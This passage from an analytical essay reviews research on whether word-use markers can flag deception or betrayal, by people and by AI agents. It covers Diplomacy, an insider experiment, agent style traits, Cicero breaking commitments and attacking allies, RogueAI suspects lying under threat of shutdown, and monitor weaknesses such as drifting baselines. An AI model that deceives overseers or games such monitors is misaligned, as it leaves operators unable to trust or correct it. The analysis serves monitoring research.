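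They also say that the classifier outperformed the human players, who they say did no better than chance. But the way they built the dataset guarantees that result. A player who saw an attack coming would have stopped helping or attacked first, so the 250 betrayals are by definition ones that the victims missed. The comparison doesn't measure how often Diplomacy players notice a coming betrayal.

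A separate classifier was used to predict the timing of betrayal. Its data included only friendships that ended in betrayal, and the task was to distinguish the season just before the last friendly act from all earlier ones. Those final seasons made up 14 percent of the total, so a program that never raised an alarm would be 86 percent accurate but miss every one of them. Performance was therefore measured with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of final seasons caught. The classifier scored 0.31, while flagging every season would score about 0.25. Its Matthews correlation coefficient was 0.17. Together these scores imply that roughly one alarm in four or five was correct, compared with one in seven for random alarms.

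Of the false alarms, 39 percent came within two seasons of the last friendly act. Niculae and colleagues take this as a hint that the signs sometimes appear a little early. But if 14 percent of seasons were final ones, about a third of the non-final seasons must have been that close to the end, so 39 percent is only slightly more than chance would produce.

### What hindsight hides

Matching is a good way to test whether a marker comes before an act, because it rules out the age of the friendship and the stage of the game as explanations. Counting seasons backwards from the attack shows when each marker changed, but the researchers could do this only because they knew when the attack happened.

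A player in the middle of a game doesn't know whether an attack is coming, let alone when. One classifier worked on data in which about half the seasons came from friendships that ended in betrayal, and the other assumed a betrayal was certain. Nobody tested the two together on games in progress. The study also left out friendships that faded or ended in a single hostile act, and these ambiguous cases are probably the hardest to classify. Where harmful acts are rarer than in this sample, a larger share of the classifiers' alarms would be false.

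To properly measure how early a monitor can warn of betrayal, researchers would need to fix the rule for raising an alarm in advance. They would apply it to each message as it arrived, in every friendship, and record how long before the betrayal the first alarm came and how many alarms came in friendships that lasted. For AI agents, they could match each harmful run with harmless runs of the same model on the same task, and compare them after the same number of steps. Otherwise the monitor might only be detecting that agents write differently late in a long job.

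### Insiders in a simulated office

In an experiment, researchers can avoid hindsight by choosing at random who will do the harm. *Detecting insider threats to organizations through language change* (Taylor, Dando and colleagues, 2013) did this with 54 psychology students, who spent six hours playing police investigators. The students worked in teams of four, searched databases and shared what they found by email. The day had four periods of about an hour each.

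After the first period, the researchers secretly approached 14 randomly chosen students and offered each £20 to pass information to an outsider. All 14 agreed. They received another task and another £20 in each of the two remaining periods, and nearly all completed every task.

The researchers ran everyone's emails through LIWC. Their manuscript, *Detecting Insider Threats Through Language Change*, gives the average rates for each period.

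| Share of words | Period 1 (before recruitment) | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" words, insiders | 3.05% | 3.54% | 2.93% | 1.60% |
| "I" words, co-workers | 2.31% | 1.94% | 2.22% | 2.24% |
| All personal pronouns, insiders | 7.88% | 8.67% | 7.61% | 5.33% |
| All personal pronouns, co-workers | 7.15% | 5.72% | 5.45% | 5.83% |

Taylor and colleagues conclude that insiders became more self-focused. The statistical tests show that the two groups diverged, but the insiders changed less than that divergence suggests. In period 2, they used "I" words 1.6 percentage points more than their co-workers. About 0.7 points of that gap existed before the researchers recruited anyone, 0.5 came from a rise among the insiders, and 0.4 from a fall among the co-workers. By period 4, the insiders used "I" less than everyone else.

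The insiders' greater use of "I" also conflicts with research on lying, in which liars usually said "I" less. Both findings could be right, since an insider isn't necessarily lying in any particular email. A more mundane explanation is that insiders asked for access to databases as part of their secret task, and such requests naturally contain "I" and "you". The experiment had no group with an innocent side task, so it can't separate the effect of disloyalty from that of having an extra task.

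The insiders' style also drifted away from their co-workers'. The researchers scored how closely two people matched in their rates of nine kinds of function word. The match declined for everyone as the work got harder, but faster for insiders (p < 0.001). This is the study's most direct evidence about function words, and it again depends on comparing two people. The side errand could also explain the faster decline, because people working on different things write different emails.

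A model that combined pronouns, emotion words, words about thinking and the matching score classified 83 percent of the students correctly from period 2, and 93 percent from all three later periods. Labeling every student a co-worker would be right 74 percent of the time, so 83 percent means 45 of the 54 students classified correctly instead of 40. The 93 percent is hardly evidence, because the full model used fifteen language scores to pick out 14 insiders, and the researchers report no test on new people. The weight on the period 2 matching score also went from −6.33 to +34.19 when the later periods were added, a typical symptom of overfitting. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the small sample may have inflated the accuracy.

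No independent replication seems to have appeared. *Developing an ‘Insider Language Index’ as a composite measure* (Martlew, Ball and colleagues, 2025) analysed interviews held with participants after the same simulation ended. The nine insiders used "I" for 9.1 percent of their words, compared with 5.3 percent for the others. But they also said "I" about twice as often as the others when describing the first period, before they had become insiders, and no more often when describing the second. The high rate may come from the strain of deceiving an interviewer, which the researchers had paid them to do, but it can't come from what they were doing in the period they described.

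Because the researchers chose the insiders at random, the experiment gives better evidence than the Diplomacy study that the covert role caused the change in language. But it gives weaker evidence that such a change can warn of a leak, because the emails in each period came from the same hour as the leak, and the analysis doesn't separate those sent before it from those sent after. At best, the emails from period 2 might have warned of the leaks in periods 3 and 4. An experiment on AI agents could provide both kinds of evidence if researchers gave a covert task to randomly chosen agents and delayed the opportunity to carry it out.

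### Later work on lies in Diplomacy

Later studies of Diplomacy have mostly moved away from style. In *It Takes Two to Negotiate*, Jaidka, Ahuja and Ng (2023) used 13,132 messages that senders had labelled as true or false and recipients had labelled as believable or not. They tried to predict whether a message seemed honest to its recipient, rather than whether it was honest, from negotiation strategies such as friendliness and reasoning, and found that the strategies were not enough.

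Language models have also played Diplomacy. The best known is Cicero, which Meta built from a language model and a strategic planner. *AI Deception* (2023) describes transcripts in which Cicero made a commitment it never intended to keep and attacked allies once they were no longer useful.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 games between Cicero and people, and had the people mark the lies they told and the lies they suspected. How honest Cicero seemed was a poor guide to how it behaved. Players suspected 14.4 percent of its messages, but only 7.1 percent of those from other people, yet the researchers detected broken commitments in 0.76 percent of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5 percent of the messages people sent each other. People also reported telling each other 45 lies, of which the recipients correctly identified five.

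Wongkamjan and colleagues detected broken commitments without analyzing writing style. A program translated each message into the moves it promised and checked whether the sender's orders included them. About half of its detections were correct (precision 0.51), and it found 71 percent of the broken commitments, so small differences between players are uncertain. The check also can't warn of a betrayal in advance, because it needs the final orders. But Cicero writes its messages from a list of planned moves, which the researchers could record. Comparing its latest plan with its earlier promises could in principle reveal a betrayal before Cicero submitted its orders.

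*Should I Trust You?* (2025) presents a detector that uses reinforcement learning to help players recognise offers that are too good to be true. In one example, Russia offered to withdraw its units if Austria left Serbia, and the detector caught the lie while a baseline language model missed it. The detector examines what a deal would do on the board, so it can warn a player before the attack. None of these studies tests whether a language model's style changes before it betrays an ally.

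## Thousands of agent runs: how much of an agent's style belongs to the model

To notice a change in an agent's style, a monitor has to know how that agent normally writes. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) appears to contain the most extensive measurements so far. Zhao, Gao and colleagues collected 345,667 trajectories from 21 benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks such as fixing software bugs or answering customers' requests, and ran LIWC-22 on a sample of them. They wanted to separate the model's habits from those that come from the task or the harness, which is the software that gives a model its instructions, carries out its commands and returns the results.

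The researchers discarded runs that had fewer than five steps or no recorded text, and runs in which several agents worked together. They kept only models that had attempted at least two of 12 kinds of task. They capped each combination of model, task and harness at 30 runs so that the most common combinations wouldn't dominate. This left 27,803 runs, covering 80 models and 50 harnesses. Without teams of agents, the sample can't be used to study how agents write to each other.

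### Stripping out the code

LIWC would treat a file path or an error log as words. The researchers therefore took only text that the agent itself had generated, leaving out users' messages and tool results, and then applied a series of pattern-matching rules. The rules delete:

- blocks of code, and commands quoted inside a sentence
- web addresses, file paths, markup tags, and long numbers or identifiers
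- lines that begin with a command prompt, and lines in which fewer than 55 percent of the characters are letters, such as tables and much terminal output.

Some harnesses make the agent write its messages as structured data. From these messages, the researchers kept fields with names such as "plan" or "thought" and dropped the fields that held commands.

Suppose an agent writes, "Now I will check which jobs read /var/backups/nightly before I run `rm -rf old`." The rules remove the path and the command, which leaves ten words. Two of them are "I", a share of 20 percent. If LIWC counted each part of the path and the command as a word, the total would be 16 and the share of "I" would be 12.5 percent. Without cleaning, mentioning more files would make an agent seem less self-focused.

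Zhao and colleagues counted only runs with at least 50 words of prose after cleaning. In a shorter text, one extra "I" moves the rate by more than two percentage points. Fifty words is still far too few to judge one run, but the study averaged over about 350 runs per model. The cutoff also excludes agents that write almost no prose.

Pooling the agent's reasoning with its messages was a less satisfactory choice. Some providers hide or summarise their models' reasoning, so part of the apparent difference in style between models may come from which text the benchmark recorded. Pooling could also hide a change of stance if an agent became more doubtful in its reasoning but more confident in its messages, because the two shifts could cancel out.

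### Removing the effects of task and harness

For each feature, such as the share of "I", the researchers fitted a statistical model of the form

rate in a run = overall average + task effect + harness effect + model effect + remainder

and then subtracted the task and harness effects. If customer service raised the use of "we" by two percentage points, for example, they would subtract two points from every customer service run. The model effect is in the equation because a harness used mostly by one model would otherwise absorb that model's habits. They dropped harnesses that had run only one model, since nothing could separate the two effects there.

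This correction assumes that a harness shifts every model's style by the same amount, which is doubtful. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, had teams of agents play a survival game in which each could keep private notes and message its teammates. When the researchers switched off reasoning in a Gemma model, its notes grew from 153 characters to 228, and the share containing words such as "will", "next" or "then" rose from 36.6 percent to 73.9. When they turned Gemini's reasoning down to its minimum, its notes shrank from 207 characters to 69 and its messages from 132 to 53. Similar changes of setting made one model's notes longer and the other's shorter, so subtracting the same number from both can't correct for the effect.

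### Three tests for a trait

Zhao and colleagues then kept only the features that passed three tests.

| A feature had to be | What the researchers computed | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable within a task | The correlation between the averages of two random halves of a model's runs on one kind of task | 0.7 |
| Consistent across tasks | The correlation between models' averages on one kind of task and on another, averaged over pairs of tasks | 0.3 |
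| Different between models | The share of the feature's variance that lies between models, as against between runs of the same model | 0.10 |

The first threshold is less strict than it looks because it applies after a correction for halving the sample. The two halves need a correlation of only about 0.54 to meet it. The second threshold is low because it requires agents to be only as consistent as people, and correlations in research on human personality rarely exceed 0.3.

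Of 107 linguistic features, 48 passed all three tests. These include nearly all the main kinds of function word: pronouns, articles, prepositions, conjunctions, auxiliary verbs and negations. So models use function words in stable ways that carry over from one kind of task to another.

The third test also shows how much an agent varies around its own average. After the correction for task and harness, differences between models accounted for 49 percent of the variance in "we", the highest figure for any feature. The figure was 32 percent for "I", 14 percent for negations and 11 percent for LIWC's authenticity score. So about two thirds of the remaining variation in "I" was between runs of the same model. Some of that must come from noise in short texts and some from the details of each job. Some might reflect the agent's stance, but the study did not test this.

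Psychologists distinguish traits, which are lasting tendencies, from states, which come and go. The three tests select for traits, so they can reject a word that would be useful as an alarm, which has to detect states. For example, a word that agents used only when they were about to deceive someone would have nearly the same average rate in every model, so it would fail the third test. LIWC's category of tentative words, such as "perhaps", is not among the 48 that passed, but this is not evidence against using hedges as a warning sign.

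### Four styles of writing

Many of the 48 features overlap, so the researchers used factor analysis, which finds groups of features that rise and fall together from one model to the next. Four factors accounted for 71 percent of the variation between models. The researchers then named each factor based on the words in it.

| Factor | More of | Less of | Among the highest scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
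| Talkative | Articles, auxiliary verbs, pronouns such as "it" | Numbers, long words | GPT-4o, the Llama 3 models |
| Responsible | "we", "you", "please", "thanks" | "I", "actually" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o |
| Energetic | "let me check", "I need to look at", "Great" | Conjunctions, adjectives | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, MiniMax-M2.1 |
| Absolutist | "not", "never", "all", "always" | Adjectives, positive words | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 |

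The total share of function words loads almost entirely on the talkative factor, at 0.95. (A loading measures how closely a feature follows a factor, and 1 is the maximum.) This factor separates models that write whole sentences from models that write clipped notes full of figures and technical terms, and despite its name it has nothing to do with length. A monitor that tracked the total share of function words would therefore mostly measure whether the agent wrote in sentences.

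"I" loads at −0.62 on responsible and +0.62 on energetic. A rise in "I" could mean that an agent has stopped writing "we" and "please", or that it has started to narrate its own work ("I need to look at the log"). The count alone isn't enough to tell which, just as it wasn't enough to tell pain from low rank in people.

To see how far the factors depended on any one kind of task, the researchers repeated the analysis 12 times, leaving out a different kind each time. The first three factors changed little, with average similarities between 0.93 and 0.97 on a scale where 1 means an identical pattern. The absolutist factor was less stable. Its similarity fell to 0.61 without the software engineering tasks, and it had no counterpart without the dialogue tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 also appears twice in the list of scores, under two forms of its name, with absolutist scores of 2.38 and −0.66, measured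 in standard deviations across models. If both entries are the same model, as the names suggest, the gap of about three standard deviations came from something other than the model, such as the harness or the settings. Negations are the core of this factor, so it would be unwise to read much into an agent's rate of "not".

### What "responsible" measures

The "responsible" factor measures vocabulary, not how careful an agent is. Suppose one agent writes, "We can safely delete the old backups now, thanks for your patience!" Another writes, "I have not actually checked whether the payroll job reads these backups." The first message has the vocabulary of a "responsible" model and the second has that of an "irresponsible" one, though the second agent is plainly more careful.

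LIWC's clout score has the highest loading on this factor, at 0.92, so the label "responsible" describes much the same pattern of words that psychologists linked to rank in people. Zhao and colleagues didn't check whether models that score high on the factor behave more responsibly, for example by asking before they delete something.

Scores on this factor fall steeply with release date (r = −0.68), which accounts for about 46 percent of the variation between models. If the factor measured responsibility in the ordinary sense, AI models would have become much less responsible since 2024. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the scores fell because training on agent tasks rewards brief, plan-driven work over the conversational manner of earlier models. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the fall in the talkative and energetic scores (r = −0.36 and −0.53). Models that scored as more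 "responsible" also completed fewer tasks (r = −0.31), but that may be because they tended to be older and less capable.

Models' descriptions of themselves predicted little of this, so a developer can't learn an agent's normal style by asking it. On a questionnaire about the Big Five, the five dimensions psychologists commonly use to describe personality, "energetic" models hardly rated themselves as more extraverted (r = 0.07, p = 0.58), and "responsible" ones rated themselves slightly less agreeable, if anything (r = −0.20, p = 0.11). In people, self-reported traits usually correlate with matching behaviour at about 0.30. The p-values imply a sample of roughly 65 models, which would detect a correlation of that size only about two times in three, so a modest link remains possible. The correlation with agreeableness would also be low if "please" and "we" are a poor measure of it.

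### Recognising a model by its words

Other researchers have tested the same idea in reverse, by trying to identify which model wrote a text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five chat models from 2024 and trained a classifier on the answers. It identified the right model 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. Accuracy hardly dropped when the researchers shuffled the words in each answer, so most of the signal must be in how often each model uses each word, which LIWC also measures.

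Instructions did little to remove these habits. With four smaller models, the classifier was 96.3 percent accurate on ordinary answers, 93.0 percent when the prompt asked for a single short paragraph, and 91.4 percent when it asked for plain text without formatting. Models with a common origin were harder to tell apart. The classifier distinguished four sizes of Qwen2.5 with only 59.8 percent accuracy, compared with 25 percent for guessing. But it distinguished a Qwen model from the version that had not yet been trained as an assistant with 96.8 percent accuracy. This suggests that the later stages of training, which developers often repeat, strongly shape a model's style.

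Simple word counts can identify which model wrote a text nearly as well as the neural network that Sun and colleagues used. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026), a classifier based on word frequencies correctly identified which of seven models wrote a passage 98.7 percent of the time, but it was far less accurate once another model had rewritten the text.

*Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) extended the method to conversations. Its classifiers used the frequencies of words and short strings of characters, along with measures such as sentence length, punctuation and the percentage of function words. They were 98 percent accurate at identifying which of six models was speaking. They also averaged 91 percent accuracy at telling which of two system prompts the same model was following. A system prompt is the standing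 instruction an operator gives a model, such as to be concise or to sound like a teacher. Accuracy was nearly 99 percent when one prompt was a short summary of the other, and below 80 percent when it was a paraphrase. An operator who trims an agent's instructions can therefore change its style enough for a classifier to detect, without changing its intentions, if it has any.

Recognising an agent is harder when the classifier wasn't trained on it. White and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether two conversations came from the same agent, and tested it on system prompts that weren't in its training data. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a random matching pair scores higher than a random non-matching one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network reached 0.77 with one pair of conversations and 0.94 with 50 conversations per agent, while methods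 based on word counts reached at most 0.68 with one pair. In conversations of 24 turns, performance also fell from 0.86 in the first six turns to 0.77 later, perhaps because the system prompt's influence fades. Comparing agents at the same stage of a job would therefore be sensible, much as the Diplomacy researchers matched friendships by length.

The harness also matters for identification. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) examines whether the order and timing of clicks can identify the model behind a web-browsing agent. It defines this as identifying the model in combination with a particular harness, since the clicks reflect both.

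### Agents that resemble their owners

The person who uses an agent also influences its style. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 10,659 agents with their owners on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and their owners are supposed only to watch. The comparison was possible because each agent's profile links to its owner's Twitter account. Of 18 style features, 16 had a statistically significant positive correlation between agent and owner. The correlation was 0.09 for "I", 0.10 for "we" and 0.14 for words such as "they".

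These correlations are small. The owner's habits account for less than one percent of the differences between agents in their use of "I", so the choice of model matters far more. But the comparison is noisy because it uses at most ten tweets per person. Luo and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that a person's style on one platform correlates with their style on another at only about 0.10 to 0.15.

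Deliberate instructions don't seem to be the whole cause. Among the roughly half of agents with no public profile text, the correlation for "I" was 0.10, about the same as in the full sample. The researchers favour the explanation that agents absorb their owners' habits from conversations and files over weeks of use, but they could not see owners' private instructions.

Shared language may also have contributed to the resemblance. The researchers' sampling steps include no filter for English, so an owner and an agent writing in Spanish would both score near zero on English pronouns. Owners may also choose models whose style they like. The resemblance is probably real, but learning may explain less of it than the researchers think.

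### A baseline that expires

All of this means that an alarm has to compare an agent with itself. A simple version would compute

z = (x − m) / s

where x is the rate of some word in the current run, and m and s are the average and standard deviation of that rate in earlier, harmless runs. Those earlier runs need to share the model version, system prompt, harness, reasoning settings and kind of task. Otherwise the alarm may go off because the operator installed new software.

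Based on the figures from Zhao and colleagues, a monitor that uses one baseline for all models would flag harmless runs from some models far more often than from others. Suppose it flags any run in which the rate of "I" is two standard deviations above the average for all runs. With 32 percent of the variance between models, and assuming bell-shaped distributions, it would flag about 0.8 percent of harmless runs from a typical model. For a model whose usual rate is two standard deviations above the average across models, it would flag about 15 percent, simply because that model says "I" more often.

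A model's own baseline avoids this, but if an agent has deceived its users in the same way from the beginning, the deception is part of the baseline and doesn't look unusual.

The baseline also goes out of date. The table gives scores for successive versions of Anthropic's Sonnet, again in standard deviations across all the models.

| Version | Talkative | Responsible | Energetic | Absolutist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
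| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 1.06 | 4.33 | −0.24 | −1.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 0.38 | 1.67 | 0.33 | −0.23 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 1.09 | −0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | 0.24 | −0.18 | 1.50 | −0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | −0.57 | −0.01 | 1.18 | −0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | −1.30 | −0.79 | −0.96 |

The dated versions came out three to five months apart. The first two have the same name, but their "responsible" scores differ by 2.66 standard deviations. Some of that gap may come from differences in benchmarks and harnesses, because the correction can't fully remove their effects. Even so, a company would have to collect a new set of harmless runs at every upgrade.

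A model upgrade may go unnoticed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that a published evaluation may therefore describe a model that the provider no longer serves.

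Undisclosed changes to a model are cheap to detect. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tracked 189 models hosted by ten providers for more than four months, sending each the same tiny request every hour and looking for sudden shifts in the probabilities it gave to possible next words. The paper concluded that undisclosed changes are pervasive. Checking one model every hour would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The method works only if the provider reveals these probabilities. A shift doesn't show that the model's style has changed, but it is a reason for the operator to check the baseline.

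None of this research tests whether an agent's style shifts before the agent does harm. Zhao and colleagues measured stable traits and counted words over whole runs, so their counts can't show when a change began. They divided the runs into early, middle and late thirds only to analyse the agents' actions.

Their sample includes 893 runs from MALT, a dataset of agents behaving in ways that threaten the integrity of evaluations. Five models produced these runs in a single harness. The researchers used them, like the rest of the sample, to measure traits. Someone could instead use them for a matched comparison like the one in the Diplomacy study, with misbehaving runs in place of betrayals.

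## An interrogation game: surface markers of a model permitted to deceive

Researchers can test whether deception changes an agent's style by comparing a model with itself, once with something to hide and once without. RogueAI, a browser game built at the University of Trieste, comes close to this. The player questions two AI suspects about an incident, knowing that one of them may lie, and decides which to shut off. Both suspects are GPT-4.1, so differences between models can't reveal the liar.

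*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes 415 games that visitors to an Italian science festival completed in Italian over three days. Players could ask each agent up to four questions, and neither agent saw the other's conversation. The game had three stories: an offensive email sent from a festival's account, a theft of a university's bank passwords, and a break-in at a superhero research facility.

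The software assigned the roles at random, using a system prompt. One agent had to tell the truth. The other was guilty and was allowed, but not required, to lie. Both agents were told in their prompts that the AI judged guilty would be permanently shut off, so both had the same reason to sound innocent.

### Hedges, short answers and questions in return

The researchers counted a few simple features in 2,269 answers.

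| Marker | Truthful agent | Deceptive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Words per answer | 75.1 | 70.7 |
| Answers containing a hedge | 16.6% | 29.8% |
| Hedges per answer | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Question marks per answer | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Ellipses per answer | 0.004 | 0.024 |

The deceptive agent hedged nearly twice as often and asked the player three times as many questions. It also wrote slightly less, whereas the students in Hancock's chat experiment wrote more when they lied. Every difference except the one for ellipses was significant at p < 0.001.

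These tests treated every answer as independent, but answers in one game are related because they come from the same player and build on the same conversation. The differences in hedging and questions are too large for this to matter much. Each agent gave about 2.7 answers per game, and even if those answers together carried only as much information as one, the gap in hedging would still be about four standard errors.

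The hedge count is crude. It searches for 19 Italian expressions, such as "forse" (perhaps) and "non ricordo" (I don't remember), and counts some of them twice, because "se non ricordo male" (if I remember rightly) also contains "non ricordo". It also counts "potrebbe" (could) both when an agent doubts its own account and when it suggests that somebody else could have broken in. A guilty suspect has good reason to suggest other culprits, so some of the hedges counted may be accusations.

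Few of the markers are function words. Counting "I" would also work less well in Italian than in English, because Italian speakers usually drop the pronoun, and the verb ending shows who is speaking.

### Picking the liar out of two

For each game, the researchers averaged each agent's counts and subtracted one agent's averages from the other's. They then fitted a logistic regression to these differences and the averages. Question marks had the largest weight (1.33), followed by hedges (0.96), ellipses (0.78) and word count (−0.61). The weight for word count was negative because the liar tended to write less. Ellipses matter less than their weight suggests, since the deceptive agent used only about one ellipsis per 40 answers.

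The classifier named the right agent in 75.6 percent of games it had not trained on. The players were right in 56.6 percent, and always naming the agent that wrote less would have been right in 60.8 percent. This word-count rule beat the players by only about 17 games out of 415, which could be luck, especially since the researchers already knew which agent tended to write less. The classifier beat the players by about 79 games, which is too many to be luck.

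The comparison with players wasn't entirely fair, because the classifier learned from more than 300 solved games and a first-time player had none. Players also gained little from asking more questions. Those who used all eight were right 56.4 percent of the time. Accuracy was 50.6 percent in games where the player accused an agent of lying and 60.2 percent in the others, but that gap could still be chance (p ≈ 0.06). Candussio and colleagues suggest that players checked what the agents claimed and overlooked how they spoke. That is plausible, but the study didn't measure what players paid attention to.

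The classifier had another advantage that a real monitor would lack. In every game, exactly one of the two agents was known to be the deceiver, so the classifier could compare the deceiver with an honest twin. Under the same bell-curve assumptions as for human liars, a judgment of a single agent is correct with probability Φ(d/2), where d is now the gap between deceivers' and honest agents' average scores. Choosing the agent with the higher score as the deceiver is correct with probability Φ(d/√2), if the two scores are independent.

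An accuracy of 75.6 percent implies that d is about 0.98, which would give about 69 percent accuracy for a single agent. The real figure is probably lower, because the player asked both agents much the same questions in nearly two thirds of games. The agents' scores therefore probably rise and fall together, which makes comparing them more useful, as with Diplomacy allies who write alike. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, d is only 0.69 and single-agent accuracy is about 64 percent.

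Even these estimates apply only to the same three stories. The classifier was trained and tested on all three, and Candussio and colleagues don't report how it would do on a story it hadn't seen. Newman's equations for human liars fell to chance on new topics. The game also can't show whether the signs appear before a harmful act, because the questioning begins after the crime.

### What the prompts told the agents to do

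The most serious problem is that the prompts may have produced the signs directly. The deceptive agent has instructions to "divert without giving a direct answer" if the player asks how it sent the email. The prompts for the other two stories contain similar lines. Answering a question with another question is an obvious way to divert, and question marks were the classifier's strongest sign.

The truthful agent's prompt could also have affected the counts. The agent had to explain anything it left out, which takes extra words, and in the superhero story it had to use a "precise" tone, which discourages hedging. The classifier may therefore have learned to tell the two sets of instructions apart rather than to detect deception. If so, it might also label an honest agent deceptive when an operator has told that agent to deflect questions about other customers.

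The researchers also didn't check which answers were false. The deceptive agent could tell the truth when that helped it, and the analysis counted those answers as deceptive too. The results therefore show how a model writes when it plays a guilty suspect, which may differ from how it writes when it lies.

Researchers who train activation probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal states, have had the same difficulty. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) point out that the system prompt alone often reveals which examples are lies, because researchers use one prompt to produce lies and another to produce truthful answers. They found that many existing probes responded strongly to features that merely correlate with truth in the training data, such as whether the model was following instructions. To separate those features from truth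 itself, they placed true and false answers under the same system prompt. A new version of RogueAI could do something similar by giving both agents the deceptive prompt and checking each answer against the facts of the story.

### Much weaker signs in Werewolf

Other games show how much the signs depend on the set-up. In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) analysed 150 games of Werewolf that 12 models played in Chinese. In Werewolf, a hidden group of wolves kills a player each night, and during the day everyone debates and votes on whom to eliminate. Some players on the villagers' side have special powers. The seer, for example, can check whether another player is a wolf.

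Cui and colleagues compared 1,394 statements by ordinary wolves with 1,791 by ordinary villagers, adjusting for the model and the length of the statement. The wolves hedged more, as in RogueAI, but only by about six extra dictionary matches per 10,000 words. They also used more words that express certainty and referred to themselves slightly more, whereas human liars tend to say "I" less.

A rank-biserial correlation makes the two games roughly comparable. It is the chance that a random deceiver's statement scores higher than a random honest one, minus the chance of the reverse. For hedging it was 0.022 in Werewolf, so hedging was almost useless as a sign of deception there. In RogueAI, the share of answers with a hedge gives 0.298 − 0.166 = 0.132, six times as large. The games differ in language, models and rules, so we can't say which of these caused the gap.

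The strongest sign in Werewolf was "emotional intensification", with a correlation of 0.145. Nearly all of it came from one word, "tai" (too), which one wolf used to call two matching reports "too much of a coincidence". When the researchers removed "tai" from the dictionary, the difference between wolves and villagers vanished. Human ratings of how emotional the statements sounded correlated only weakly with the score.

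Cui and colleagues also trained a classifier on short strings of characters. It distinguished the wolf side from ordinary villagers with 88.1 percent accuracy, and ordinary villagers from players with special powers on their own side, such as seers, with 89.8 percent accuracy. The second comparison involves no wolves, so the high accuracy in the first isn't good evidence of lie detection. The classifier was good at recognising roles, because players in different roles have different things to talk about.

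Evasion may be common when models play deceivers. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), models played 1,100 games of Among Us, in which impostors hide among a crew. Their deception was mostly equivocation, with few outright lies, and it gave them no consistent advantage. RogueAI's deceptive agent behaved similarly, but both games assigned the deceptive role.

### Vague crowds in requested misinformation

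Models show a different sign when asked to write misinformation. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked two models for neutral paragraphs and for misinformation on the same five topics, including health and elections. They counted vague phrases about groups and times, such as "many residents", "some experts" and "in recent months".

The misinformation averaged 0.90 to 1.68 of these phrases per paragraph, depending on the topic and model, while the neutral texts contained none. The samples were small, with 18 to 20 neutral texts for each model and topic, but a difference this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance.

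Vague phrases and hedges both make a claim harder to check, but a word list for one can miss the other. "Many residents reported delays" sounds confident and contains no hedge, so an English version of RogueAI's word list would miss it. A list of vague groups such as "many residents" would miss a suspect who says it can't remember where it was. Words such as "many" and "some" wouldn't be enough to signal deception, because honest reports use them too, as in "some tests failed."

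The phrases may also indicate that a model was asked to mislead, more than that its text is false. For the main part of their study, Kanaan and colleagues generated thousands of other texts by asking for misleading stories, and kept those that an automated judge found credible and likely to spread. Two annotators checked 150 of these texts and classified 114 as true, 28 as unverifiable, 8 as misleading and none as verifiably false. A model that writes about "many residents" may be satisfying a request for misinformation without stating anything a reader could disprove.

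### How far models' lies resemble human ones

Papantoniou, Papadakos and Plexousakis (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Deceptive Text Across Cultures*, checked a model's lies for the signs of deception that psychologists have reported in people. They had a small Gemma model write truthful and deceptive reviews, and opinions on sensitive topics, in five languages. It also paraphrased true and false texts written by people.

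The resemblance was partial:

- The truthful texts used more first-person pronouns and the deceptive ones more third-person pronouns, as much of the research on people would predict.
- The deceptive texts were more positive and the truthful ones more negative, the reverse of what Newman's group found, though people who write fake hotel reviews also tend to be positive.
- In English and Dutch, the deceptive texts addressed the reader as "you" more often, in phrases such as "you won't regret it!"
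- The signs hardly changed when the model impersonated writers from different countries, although earlier research found that human liars' use of pronouns varies with culture.

The evidence that deceptive texts contain more hedges was weak. Hedges were clearly more common in the deceptive texts in only two of the ten collections of paraphrases. Among the twelve sets of newly written texts, the only clear difference was that the deceptive texts had fewer hedges.

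The differences were generally larger than in the human texts, but the prompt had told the model to use the linguistic markers appropriate to truth or deception. The experiment therefore tested the model's knowledge of how liars are supposed to write, and it may have exaggerated the differences. The label "truthful" is also doubtful, because the model has never stayed in a hotel and most of the places and products it reviewed were made up.

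Detectors trained on human lies did poorly on most of the model's invented reviews, often no better than a simple baseline. The signs of deception also differed between models. In an earlier pilot with ChatGPT 3.5 and a Llama-based chatbot, Papantoniou, Papadakos and Plexousakis found that the truthful reviews were more positive than the invented ones.

Exaggerating the signs of lying would not help a model win a game. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) compares humans playing Mafia, a close relative of Werewolf, with models that played 35 games among themselves. Models in the deceptive role were consistently harder to detect than humans in the same role.

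### Lies that nobody assigned

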